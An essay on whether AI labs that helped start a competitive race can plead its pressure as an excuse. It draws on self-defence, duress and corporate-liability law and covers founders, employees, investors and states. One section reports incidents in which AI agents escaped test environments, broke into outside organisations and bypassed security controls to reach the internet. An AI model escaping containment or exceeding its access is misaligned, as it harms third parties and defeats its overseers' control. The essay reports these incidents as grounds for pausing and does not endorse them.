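Glover illustrates the second kind of case with a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, and each takes a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although together they have taken all the lunches again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his share of it.

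The existence of a race is more like the election, and its speed and safety more like the blackout. Suppose a founder can neither start nor stop a race. To use invented numbers, somebody will build the decisive system in ten years without his lab, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If he enters, it will arrive six months sooner and the chance of disaster will rise to 6 per cent, because everyone will have less time for safety work.

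Even if the race was inevitable, a founder who adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would kill eight billion people adds 80 million expected deaths. Dismissing that point as too small to matter is a mistake that Parfit illustrates with nuclear engineers. An engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but should not ignore the same chance of killing a million.

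A court applying the but-for test would probably excuse this founder after a disaster. He increased the risk by a fifth, so if his entry only ever adds risk, five of every six disasters that could follow it would have happened without him. The court would have to find that the disaster would probably have happened anyway. It is fairer to judge him by the risk he added, since he could have known about that when he entered.

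He might answer that an earlier system also brings earlier benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so even if the system ended all deaths on the day it arrived, arriving six months earlier would save at most about 30 million lives, fewer than the 80 million expected deaths. But if his entry added only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, the expected deaths would fall to 20 million, and the lives saved might outnumber them.

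The founder might also make the system safer. If his lab's research lowers the risk by two points, the overall chance of disaster falls from 5 per cent to 4, and entering the race looks justified on these numbers. But he has to ask whether other people would have done that research anyway. In one of Parfit's cases, four people are enough to rescue a hundred miners, and a fifth could save ten others elsewhere. If the fifth joins the miners' rescue, he adds nothing and ten people die. If a lab dismisses the harm it does because others would have done it anyway, it also has to discount any good work that others would have done.

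### Google after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence of one lab's effect on another comes from Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, eighteen months earlier but had not made it generally available. In December the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January it reported that, according to an internal presentation, Google would speed up its ethics reviews and "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take in releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

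LaMDA is good evidence that Google would have built chatbots without OpenAI. The rest of the evidence suggests that OpenAI affected when Google released one and how cautiously, which is close to the pressure Lab B offers as an excuse.

There are several reasons not to read too much into this episode. Releasing a product sooner doesn't necessarily mean building dangerous systems sooner, although the publicity and revenue may lead to both. Another company might have set off the same reaction a few months later. Meta had already released a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, though it caused far less alarm. ChatGPT appeared seven years after OpenAI's founding, so the episode is better evidence about the decision to release it in 2022 than about OpenAI's entry in 2015.

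Anthropic kept its first Claude for research in 2022, and the rush happened anyway. This supports the claim that one careful lab cannot stop a race. It also suggests that the timing of the rush depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to do.

### Researchers and money

The effect of researchers changing labs is harder to judge. If those who left Google for OpenAI, or OpenAI for Anthropic, would have done similar work had they stayed, their moves may have changed little. But higher pay, such as the increases when OpenAI launched, may draw more people into the field.

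New labs also attract money. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have backed another lab or spent more on its own models, in which case the investment added little to the race. It might also have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

Some critics think Anthropic's split from OpenAI helped newer companies such as xAI and Inflection raise money quickly. Others think ChatGPT would have been enough to attract that money. Inflection started in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain its founding, but it may well explain later investors' enthusiasm.

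An extra lab can matter even if it attracts no new money, because three companies find it harder to agree on a slowdown than two. Each company also has less reason to pay for safety if it is less likely to win. This effect would be small if the extra lab's staff and computers would otherwise have gone to its rivals and made them more powerful.

### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

Some evidence supports Amodei's claim that a careful lab leads its competitors to improve their practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a framework in May 2024.

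The order of events fits Amodei's account but doesn't prove it. The British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google had another reason to write them. Labs can also influence each other for the worse. A policy does little good if a company weakens it under pressure, and in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

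The claim of a race to the top is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the race would have been the same anyway. If rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety policy, they probably watch its product launches too. A lab that claims to improve its rivals' safety without affecting their speed needs to explain why they would respond to its safety policy but not its launches. Amodei at least avoids this inconsistency, because he grants that being ahead accelerates the field.

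Nobody can say with much confidence how large any of these effects were. Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT's release means guessing what a few companies would have done over the following months. It is harder to estimate what would have happened without OpenAI, because that means imagining a decade of different careers, investments and discoveries. Informed people could reasonably disagree by years about when today's systems would have arrived in that case.

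This uncertainty doesn't entitle a founder to assume he makes no difference. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his entry changes nothing and a 20 per cent chance that it adds five percentage points to the risk of disaster. The expected increase is one percentage point, the same as in the example where he knew he would bring the system forward by six months.

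## Can an AI lab regain its excuse by withdrawing?

In the law of self-defence, a person who starts a fight can regain the right to defend himself by clearly withdrawing from it. By analogy, an AI lab that helped to start a race might regain its excuse by stopping, announcing that it has stopped, letting others verify this and giving its rivals time to follow. By early December 2026, no leading lab was known to have done all of this. Anthropic had come closest, by delaying the training of its next model for at least six weeks.

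### Peterson and the windscreen wipers

*United States v. Peterson*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1973, is a standard American case on the rule. Bennie Peterson found Charles Keitt and two friends taking the windscreen wipers off his wrecked car behind his house. After an argument, Peterson went indoors for a pistol. Keitt was back in his own car and about to leave when Peterson came out and threatened to shoot him if he moved. Keitt got out, fetched a wheel wrench and walked towards Peterson with it raised. Peterson warned him to stop and shot him dead when he kept coming.

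The jury convicted Peterson of manslaughter, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict. Keitt had been in the wrong over the wipers, but he was leaving when Peterson returned with the gun. A jury could therefore treat Peterson as the initial aggressor, and an initial aggressor has no right of self-defence in the fight he starts. Peterson could have regained that right only by telling Keitt he was withdrawing and trying in good faith to do so.

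The judges cared about who began the deadly part of the quarrel, not who had misbehaved first. One could judge each round of the AI race the same way. A company that rushes out a dangerous model while its rivals are holding back has started a new round, no matter who founded the first lab.

States define the aggressor differently. Some of the statutes in Robinson's 1985 survey took the right of self-defence from anyone who "provoked" an attack. Read literally, these statutes would deny it to a man whose neighbour attacked him over the colour he painted his house. Others took the right only from an "initial aggressor", which would not include him. In an Arizona case that Robinson cites, a man went back to a clubroom where he had quarrelled over dice and killed his opponent in the fight that followed. The state's Supreme Court reversed his conviction because provocation must be "willingly and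 knowingly calculated to lead to conflict".

Founding an AI lab is more like going back to the clubroom than fetching a pistol, so the founders can say that they were never aggressors and have nothing to withdraw from.

They could defend themselves even more easily under the Model Penal Code. Section 3.04(2)(b)(i) denies deadly force only to someone who provoked the attack in the same encounter with the purpose of causing death or serious injury. A man who starts a fist fight meaning only to bruise his opponent may still defend his life if the opponent pulls a knife, though he remains guilty of the first punch. The rule would exclude hardly any founders, since hardly any provoked a rival in order to hurt someone.

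Most of the statutes Robinson surveyed restored self-defence to an ordinary aggressor who withdrew and made this clear to his opponent. Many never restored it to a person who had provoked the fight as a pretext for violence, though Alaska treated the two alike. Iowa also restored it without withdrawal if the opponent's response was "grossly disproportionate" and the provoker reasonably feared imminent death or serious injury. Robinson saw no good reason for other states not to do the same, since an excessive response is as unjustified as one that continues after the aggressor has backed off. Under Iowa's rule, if Lab B launched a product a little early and Lab A responded by abandoning all its safety tests, Lab B could respond without withdrawing first.

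### Why a provoker cannot fight back

In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan discusses a judge's example of a white supremacist who shouts racist abuse at the funeral of a black civil-rights leader. Enraged mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them. The mourners are wrong to attack him, yet few people think he is entitled to shoot.

Ferzan, a law professor, thinks the man who provoked the mourners changed his own rights against them by creating the risk that they would attack, so he has no grievance that would entitle him to fight them off. This holds only if he knew of the risk and had no good reason for creating it. Someone who leaves home knowing that a bully may be waiting keeps the right of self-defence, because people are free to leave their homes.

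Ferzan's account helps explain why withdrawal should matter. Once the provoker has clearly withdrawn, an attacker who continues is acting on more than the provocation. The account also leaves the attacker responsible for what he does. If ChatGPT provoked Google into hurrying, Google is still responsible for any shortcuts it took.

### The people around the fight

The comparison with a fight is weakest on who gets hurt. If a provoker obeys the rule against fighting back, he takes the blow himself, and if he breaks it, he hurts his opponent. When Lab B skips a safety test to keep up with Lab A, it puts the public at risk, more like a man who defends himself by firing into a crowd.

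Richard Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, argues that when someone must suffer harm, it should, other things being equal, be the person most at fault for the situation. He imagines a spectator who ignores warning signs and stands under a cliff, hoping to watch a climber fall. A blameless climber then falls towards him. The spectator may not save himself by killing the climber. A lab that recklessly entered the race and now faces bankruptcy should likewise accept the loss rather than pass a serious danger on to other people. Withdrawing for a while wouldn't change this much, because even a blameless company has little claim to save itself by endangering strangers.

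The situation is different if Lab B is trying to protect the public from Lab A. Ferzan's example is Iago, whose lies about Desdemona goad Othello into killing her. If Iago could stop Othello, he would have a duty to do so, even if it required some sacrifice. By the same reasoning, a lab that provoked its rival into building something dangerous should still be free to protect people from it, without having to withdraw first.

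The withdrawal rule matters most when a lab pleads that the pressure was too great. It also matters somewhat for the lesser-evil plea, because a lab that keeps racing helps prolong the emergency.

### What a lab would have to do

The fight cases suggest four conditions for a lab that wants to clear its prior fault:

1. It stops the racing act. Peterson could not have withdrawn by lowering his voice while he kept the gun up.
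2. It says so, because a rival who thinks the race is still on has no reason to slow down.
3. It lets others check. A fighter can see his opponent drop a knife, but people outside a lab can't see a training run stop.
4. It gives its rivals time to respond. An aggressor regains his right only when the other person keeps attacking after a chance to stop.

These conditions are generous, since self-defence law is more lenient than duress law towards people who change their minds. In the Northern Irish case Fitzpatrick, a member of a violent group lost the defence of duress even though he had wanted to leave. Even after withdrawing, an aggressor has still committed the first assault, and founders who were reckless would still be responsible for founding the lab.

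But a lab's withdrawal doesn't have to be permanent. If Lab B meets all four conditions and Lab A keeps racing, Lab B has a much better claim to the excuse when it rejoins the race, though it would still have to show that the next dangerous step was necessary.

The main steps that labs and their staff had taken by early December 2026 fall into several kinds:

| Step | Kind | What stopped | Main weakness as a withdrawal |
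|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Promise to leave the race under certain conditions | Nothing so far | OpenAI judges whether a rival meets the conditions |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Request for a way to slow down together | Nothing | It committed no company to anything |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, July to September 2026 | Pauses after incidents | Some training and testing | The labs were repairing their own controls |
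| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Offer to slow down with others | Nothing at first | The slowing depended on other companies and governments |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Delay without an incident | The main training of its next model | Other dangerous work continued |

### Promises and offers

Leaving the race would satisfy the first condition most clearly, and OpenAI's Charter promises to do so if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would then stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI is not known to have applied the promise to any rival, and it is unlikely to while each lab considers itself the most careful. Individual researchers can withdraw by resigning, but their lab remains in the race.

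Anthropic moved in the other direction with the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, which dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes some sense, because a careful lab with a long lead can pause and still be in front afterwards, but a lab that will pause only when it is well ahead has not offered to withdraw from the race.

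Axios reported that in June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to a summary from Fudan University, the proposal is conditional on well-resourced labs in several countries stopping together, each verifying that the others had stopped.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* the following month asked for less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatories. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later.

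An offer to slow down if others do is not a withdrawal, because the race continues until everyone accepts. It can still shift some of the blame. If Lab B makes an offer definite enough for Lab A to accept, and Lab A refuses, Lab A can no longer say that Lab B left it no choice. The July statement did not have this effect, because its signatories proposed no date or limit and most of them could not commit their employers.

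Amodei's essay of 12 September was more definite. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development.

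The evaluators matter because they could verify a later slowdown. But giving them access does not itself slow development, and the other two steps needed other companies or governments to act. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### Pausing after something goes wrong

OpenAI's summer pause followed a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI later said it had paused one type of training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a new flagship model, six days later.

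Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that this time the company paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

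These pauses stopped dangerous work, and OpenAI said the September one was costly. But a man who stops punching because he has broken his hand has not withdrawn from the fight, and his opponent will expect him to resume when it heals. A lab that has lost control of its models needs to stop and repair its controls whether or not it has rivals. It deserves credit for doing so, but it is still partly responsible for starting the race.

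### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's next delay looks more like a withdrawal because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

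Anthropic stopped only part of its work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a note in which Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, during the delay. It has since held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

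Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a sceptical software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But in a stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something.

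Embedded evaluators could supply better evidence, because people with employee-like access should be able to tell whether a large training run has started. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. To satisfy the third condition, the evaluators would have to be free to report what they find to rivals or the public.

Six weeks also gives rivals little time to notice a delay, believe in it and match it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. This is weak evidence that Google ignored the delay, because Amodei had not yet announced it, the October filing mentioned it in only one line among the risks to investors, and Google had probably planned its releases long before. Rivals' actions in December and January will be better evidence.

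Altman and Brockman replied within hours by proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They also said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If OpenAI cannot see what its rivals are doing, it has little reason to trust their announcements, so a withdrawal has to be checkable.

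Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. That alone doesn't prevent them from counting as a withdrawal, since an aggressor who withdraws need not promise never to fight again. Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if its safety work is unfinished in January. To complete a withdrawal, it would also have to give its rivals time to slow down and check whether they had.

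An earlier delay by Anthropic did not meet the second condition. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first Claude for about six months, but Anthropic described the decision in *Core views* after ChatGPT had been released, so rivals could hardly have slowed down in response.

### Does stopping hand over the lead?

The labs mainly reply that a lab that stops alone only hands the lead to someone less careful. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because the number of actors building it was rising rapidly. Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down by itself.

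This reply is a strong argument against leaving for good. In the earlier example, Lab B's care cut a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but its entry made the other labs hurry, which added two, for a total of 11 per cent. If Lab B now closes, its one-point reduction is lost, and the other labs may not return to their old pace. If they slow down enough to remove only half a point of the added risk, the total rises to 11.5 per cent. The present managers would then be right to stay, even though the founders were wrong to enter.

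A short delay is much easier to justify. If Lab B is three months ahead, waiting six weeks uses up half its lead but still leaves it in front. Amodei has written that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that paused for a year would probably lose first place, but one that paused for six weeks might not. A lab that is already behind has no lead to lose. Even a lab that loses first place can keep some of its good influence, since Amodei grants that a "race to the top" still works to some extent from behind.

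Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that slowing down to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time for safety work. A lab that accepts this needs a better reason for refusing to slow down than it did in 2023.

Labs have a legal reason not to agree to slow down together, because such an agreement between competitors might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful, according to UA.News. But competition law does not stop one lab from delaying its own model and inviting others to inspect it. Outlook Business reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until shared standards exist.

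Each pause also makes it harder for a lab to claim later that it could not resist the pressure. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in September and stayed in business. Anthropic postponed its next model in the same season as its stock-market listing, which raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose on the day Amodei publicised the delay, although index funds were also buying them. Anthropic had warned investors beforehand that safety measures might slow it down and reduce its revenue, so it could not easily plead that investors had left it no choice.

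## Do later employees, executives and investors inherit the fault?

Criminal fault is personal, so someone who joins an AI lab today does not inherit its founders' fault. But joining or investing in a lab is also a way of entering the race, so it can be the newcomer's own prior fault. The company remains the same legal person when its managers change, so it keeps any earlier fault of its own.

American conspiracy law makes a similar distinction. A man who joins a smuggling ring in its third year can be guilty of the conspiracy, but generally not of the smuggling his partners finished before he joined.

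### Joining in 2026

One new employee contributes very little to the race's existence. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide for people who want to do good, quotes an anonymous adviser who estimated the size of this contribution. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by 1/6,000. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person learned from the work could easily outweigh this effect. The guide warns that people could use the argument to justify unethical work. The fraction may also be too low for a gifted recruit at a leading lab, since most of those authors weren't training frontier models.

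Newcomers have had far more warning than the founders, though. A recruit in 2026 can read about the danger of racing in essays by the labs' chief executives, and some recruits know the industry well enough that they hardly need to. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*). He may have had good reasons, but after watching the industry for a decade he could not later say that competitive pressure surprised him.

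The table compares five typical people.

| Person | Awareness of the race | Contribution to it | Power to change course | Likely reasons for joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Some in 2015, much more by 2021 | Large, since the lab would not exist without its founders | Great at first, less once investors have a say | Safer AI, rivalry, money |
| Early engineer | The same published warnings, but less knowledge of the company's plans | Sometimes large, if the work makes models much stronger | Little formal power, but hard to replace | Interesting work, the lab's mission, early shares |
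| New chief executive, 2026 | Full | None to the founding, potentially large from now on | The greatest of the five, within limits set by the board | Pay, status, a wish to run the lab better |
| Safety researcher, 2026 | Full, and often expert | Small, and the work may reduce the danger | Mostly persuasion | Reducing risk, access to frontier models |
| Large investor | Depends on what the lab disclosed | Large if other money was scarce | Large with a board seat or conditions on the money | Profit, sometimes influence over safety |

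A new chief executive who played no part in founding the company may soon bear more responsibility than anyone else there. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem, though he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. The offence required no guilty state of mind, so the case is a poor guide to how much someone is to blame, but tying responsibility to power is sensible. A new chief executive is responsible for the training runs she approves, even though she isn't to blame for the race that was already under way when she arrived.

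She can also bargain before she accepts the job. If she knows that investors can overrule the safety team and doesn't ask the board to change this, she has exposed herself to the pressure she may later cite as an excuse.

### Staying and leaving

The rule in Hasan also covers a person who "remained" associated with criminals. By analogy, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2016 without foreseeing the pressure to cut safety made a new choice if he stayed after it became obvious. His fault would date from when he learned of the pressure and had a real opportunity to leave.

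An AI researcher who quits usually loses only money, whereas a gang member who tries to leave may be shot. 80,000 Hours notes that pay at the labs often rewards people for staying, at least in the first few years, and that some stay longer than they think they should. This financial pressure is a good reason to be careful about joining, but it does little to excuse staying. The position is different for someone whose visa depends on the job or who supports a sick parent, much as it was for DeMarco, who could not afford to move out.

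A departing employee also needs to be free to say why he left. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreements. They could still leave, but they had to give up money if they wanted to be free to warn other people.

Leaving one lab and founding another are separate choices. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that Dario Amodei would stay at OpenAI only if he could report directly to the board and never work with Greg Brockman again. OpenAI refused both conditions, and he left in 2021 with his sister Daniela and a dozen other employees to found Anthropic. If he had gone to a university instead, critics could hold only his work at OpenAI against him. By founding a competitor, he entered the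 race a second time, and he has to justify that decision separately.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked at two AI labs over three years and then left the industry. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, so he knew about the danger before his first job in AI. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining. He carried on even though he noticed safety researchers leaving the company and a friend tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous. He assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, which was hopeful but not absurd, since Britain held its AI safety summit that year.

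The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He continued to do pretraining there, switched to safety research, and resigned a week later, on 8 September. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at the company for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He kept his OpenAI shares. His exit shows that a well-paid researcher of 27 could afford to leave, but not that everyone at the labs can.

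Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Coxon, in his posts, accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals. He was worried about what would come next, saying that "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He therefore left because of pressure he foresaw, before anyone had asked him to take a shortcut he would have to excuse. The Hasan rule demands much the same of people with dangerous associates.

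Leaving does not undo what he did before. The Free Press Journal describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and he did that work after reading about the danger.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish article that reproduces his posts at length, includes his account of why his colleagues keep building. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic understand it, but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's staff are more aware of the danger and so are reckless unless their reason for racing is good enough, while many at OpenAI may only be negligent. This is one man's impression of two large companies, and he had spent only a few months at Anthropic.

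Coxon asked other researchers not to put their heads down and say that it is happening anyway. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him urging them to "call for different conditions". People who stay at a lab can do that too. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public and remained at Anthropic, where he works on the problem that worries them both. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His move suggests that some safety researchers can leave a lab without abandoning the field.

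### The case for joining

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his decision to join Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks the ordinary benefits of AI, such as better medicine, can't justify building superintelligence now, and that the only workable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. He adds that people can abuse this argument when they merely want "to be part of the action".

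His defence has two parts. First, he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, largely because the safety research and policy influence open to a frontier lab outweigh its part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Second, he thinks an individual job there can still do good even if he is wrong about the company. He accepts that a new employee will, by default, strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, so anyone who claims their job is an exception has to show that it is.

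80,000 Hours also bases its advice on the particular job. It recommends some work on safety, security and governance at the labs, but advises against building more powerful models, or working in sales or marketing, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. By this standard, Coxon's pretraining work was much harder to defend than what he did in his last week. The guide discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

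The guide rejects the excuse that somebody else would take the job. Labs try to hire the best applicant, so if the work is harmful, the person they choose will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have. High salaries also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case an extra applicant increases the total amount of work done. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher can expect to do more good than the runner-up.

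Carlsmith has been candid about the risk, so if Anthropic later presses him to approve something unsafe, he can't defend himself by saying that he had no reason to expect it. Like the hostage's rescuer, he would have to argue that he had a good enough reason to take the risk. He says he will try to stay financially comfortable with leaving, and that he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake.

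### The complicity objection

Some critics think that safety researchers make the labs more dangerous. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that their techniques help companies make AI products more useful, and that a lab's serious attitude to safety attracts idealistic people who then work on making models stronger. Managers can also order a safety researcher to do work she never agreed to, and dismiss her if she refuses. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies doing something milder, suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other jobs. A researcher who knows this before she joins can foresee this kind of pressure.

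The first complaint needs evidence about each technique. A method that makes a chatbot easier to sell may also make it easier to control, and people in the field disagree about which effect is larger.

Another objection is that reasoning from inside a lab may be unreliable. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *Principles for the AGI race* that people could argue plausibly, on the basis of good consequences, for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the bomb on Japan. He thinks such calculations leave out the ways a person's picture of the world may be wrong or their thinking corrupted. Shares in the company are an obvious source of corruption, and readers of Carlsmith's post urged him to refuse them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his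 family.

Anthropic seems to be aware of the problem. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that interviewers have asked applicants how they would feel if the stock went to zero. One applicant wrote anonymously that he admitted he would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. The question may put off people who care only about money, but applicants can learn what to say.

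Bagiński and Buteau take a middle position. They would praise people who join a lab and publicly criticise the race, but would be very sceptical of the motives of those who join in silence. Speaking out gives outsiders some evidence of a person's motives, and it may involve some personal sacrifice. But it can't justify the work by itself. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. Someone who believes that could perhaps defend a job watching for dangerous behaviour, but could hardly defend one making the models more powerful.

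On Kutz's view, even an employee whose work changes nothing can share responsibility for what she and her colleagues intentionally do together.

### A company with new managers

Suppose the founders of Lab B have all left and a new chief executive takes over. She discovers that an earlier board accepted money on terms that require a new model every six months. A few weeks later, when Lab A is about to release a model, she skips a safety test because Lab B would otherwise run out of money. If the pressure is great enough, she may have an excuse, since she didn't agree to those terms and has had no time to change them.

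Lab B has a weaker excuse, because when it says it had no choice, critics can point to the contract it signed. If replacing the chief executive stopped that contract from counting against the company, a company could keep the profits of a reckless decision and escape the blame.

Courts treat companies in a similar way. In *United States v. Alamo Bank of Texas* (1989), a bank had failed to report large cash transactions and then merged into another. The surviving bank argued that it should not be held responsible for conduct before the merger, but a federal appeals court upheld its conviction because the old bank continued to exist as part of it.

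A company that only buys another's assets usually does not take on the seller's liabilities. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court of California listed the traditional exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to be, if the deal amounts to a merger, if the buyer is just the old company continuing, or if the sale was a fraud to escape the seller's debts. The court added another exception, holding that a company that had bought a ladder business and kept making the same ladders could be liable to a man who fell from one made before the sale.

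Under these rules Anthropic is not OpenAI's successor, because it neither bought OpenAI nor merged with it. Anthropic therefore doesn't inherit responsibility for OpenAI's conduct as a company, though its founders remain responsible for what they did themselves while there. A lab that merges with another or only changes its legal form remains responsible for its past conduct.

The founding itself is harder to attribute to Lab B, which did not exist until the founding was over. Under American contract law, a company is not bound by a contract its founders signed before they created it, but becomes bound if it adopts the contract, for example by knowingly taking the benefits. Similarly, one could say that Lab B adopted its founders' plan when its board hired staff and raised money to carry it out.

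One objection is that a penalty on the company falls on present employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. Federal prosecutors partly allow for this, since under their guidelines they must consider whether a company has replaced the managers responsible and repaired the damage before deciding whether to charge it. New management could count in Lab B's favour for the same reason, but only if it changes what created the pressure, for instance by renegotiating the contract.

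### Investors

Owning shares does not normally make someone liable for what a company does. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable merely because it owned and controlled a subsidiary. The parent could be directly liable if it had itself run the plant's operations, especially those involving the pollution. An investor who demands an earlier release has likewise gone beyond owning shares, and has helped create the pressure that the lab will later cite as an excuse.

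What investors knew depends on what the lab told them. *Why I think it's net harmful* says that Anthropic pitched investors a model ten times more capable. Anyone who invested after such a pitch knew he was funding faster progress. Early investors have a better excuse if, as the Effective Altruism Forum post claims, they had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier.

Investors can also say that someone else would have supplied the money. This excuse is stronger for them than for employees, because another investor's dollar buys the same computers. It works for a small investor in a funding round that many others wanted to join. It is weaker for Musk's early gifts to OpenAI, which then had no product to attract other money. People who own shares in a lab through an index fund have usually made no decision about AI.

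## Can a state plead an AI race it helped to start?

In international law, a state can't plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation if it contributed substantially to the emergency. The United States and China have both helped to create the AI race between them, so on a strict reading neither could plead it as a defence. A government can reply that its citizens still need protection. This is a better answer than most companies have, but it applies only to steps that actually protect people.

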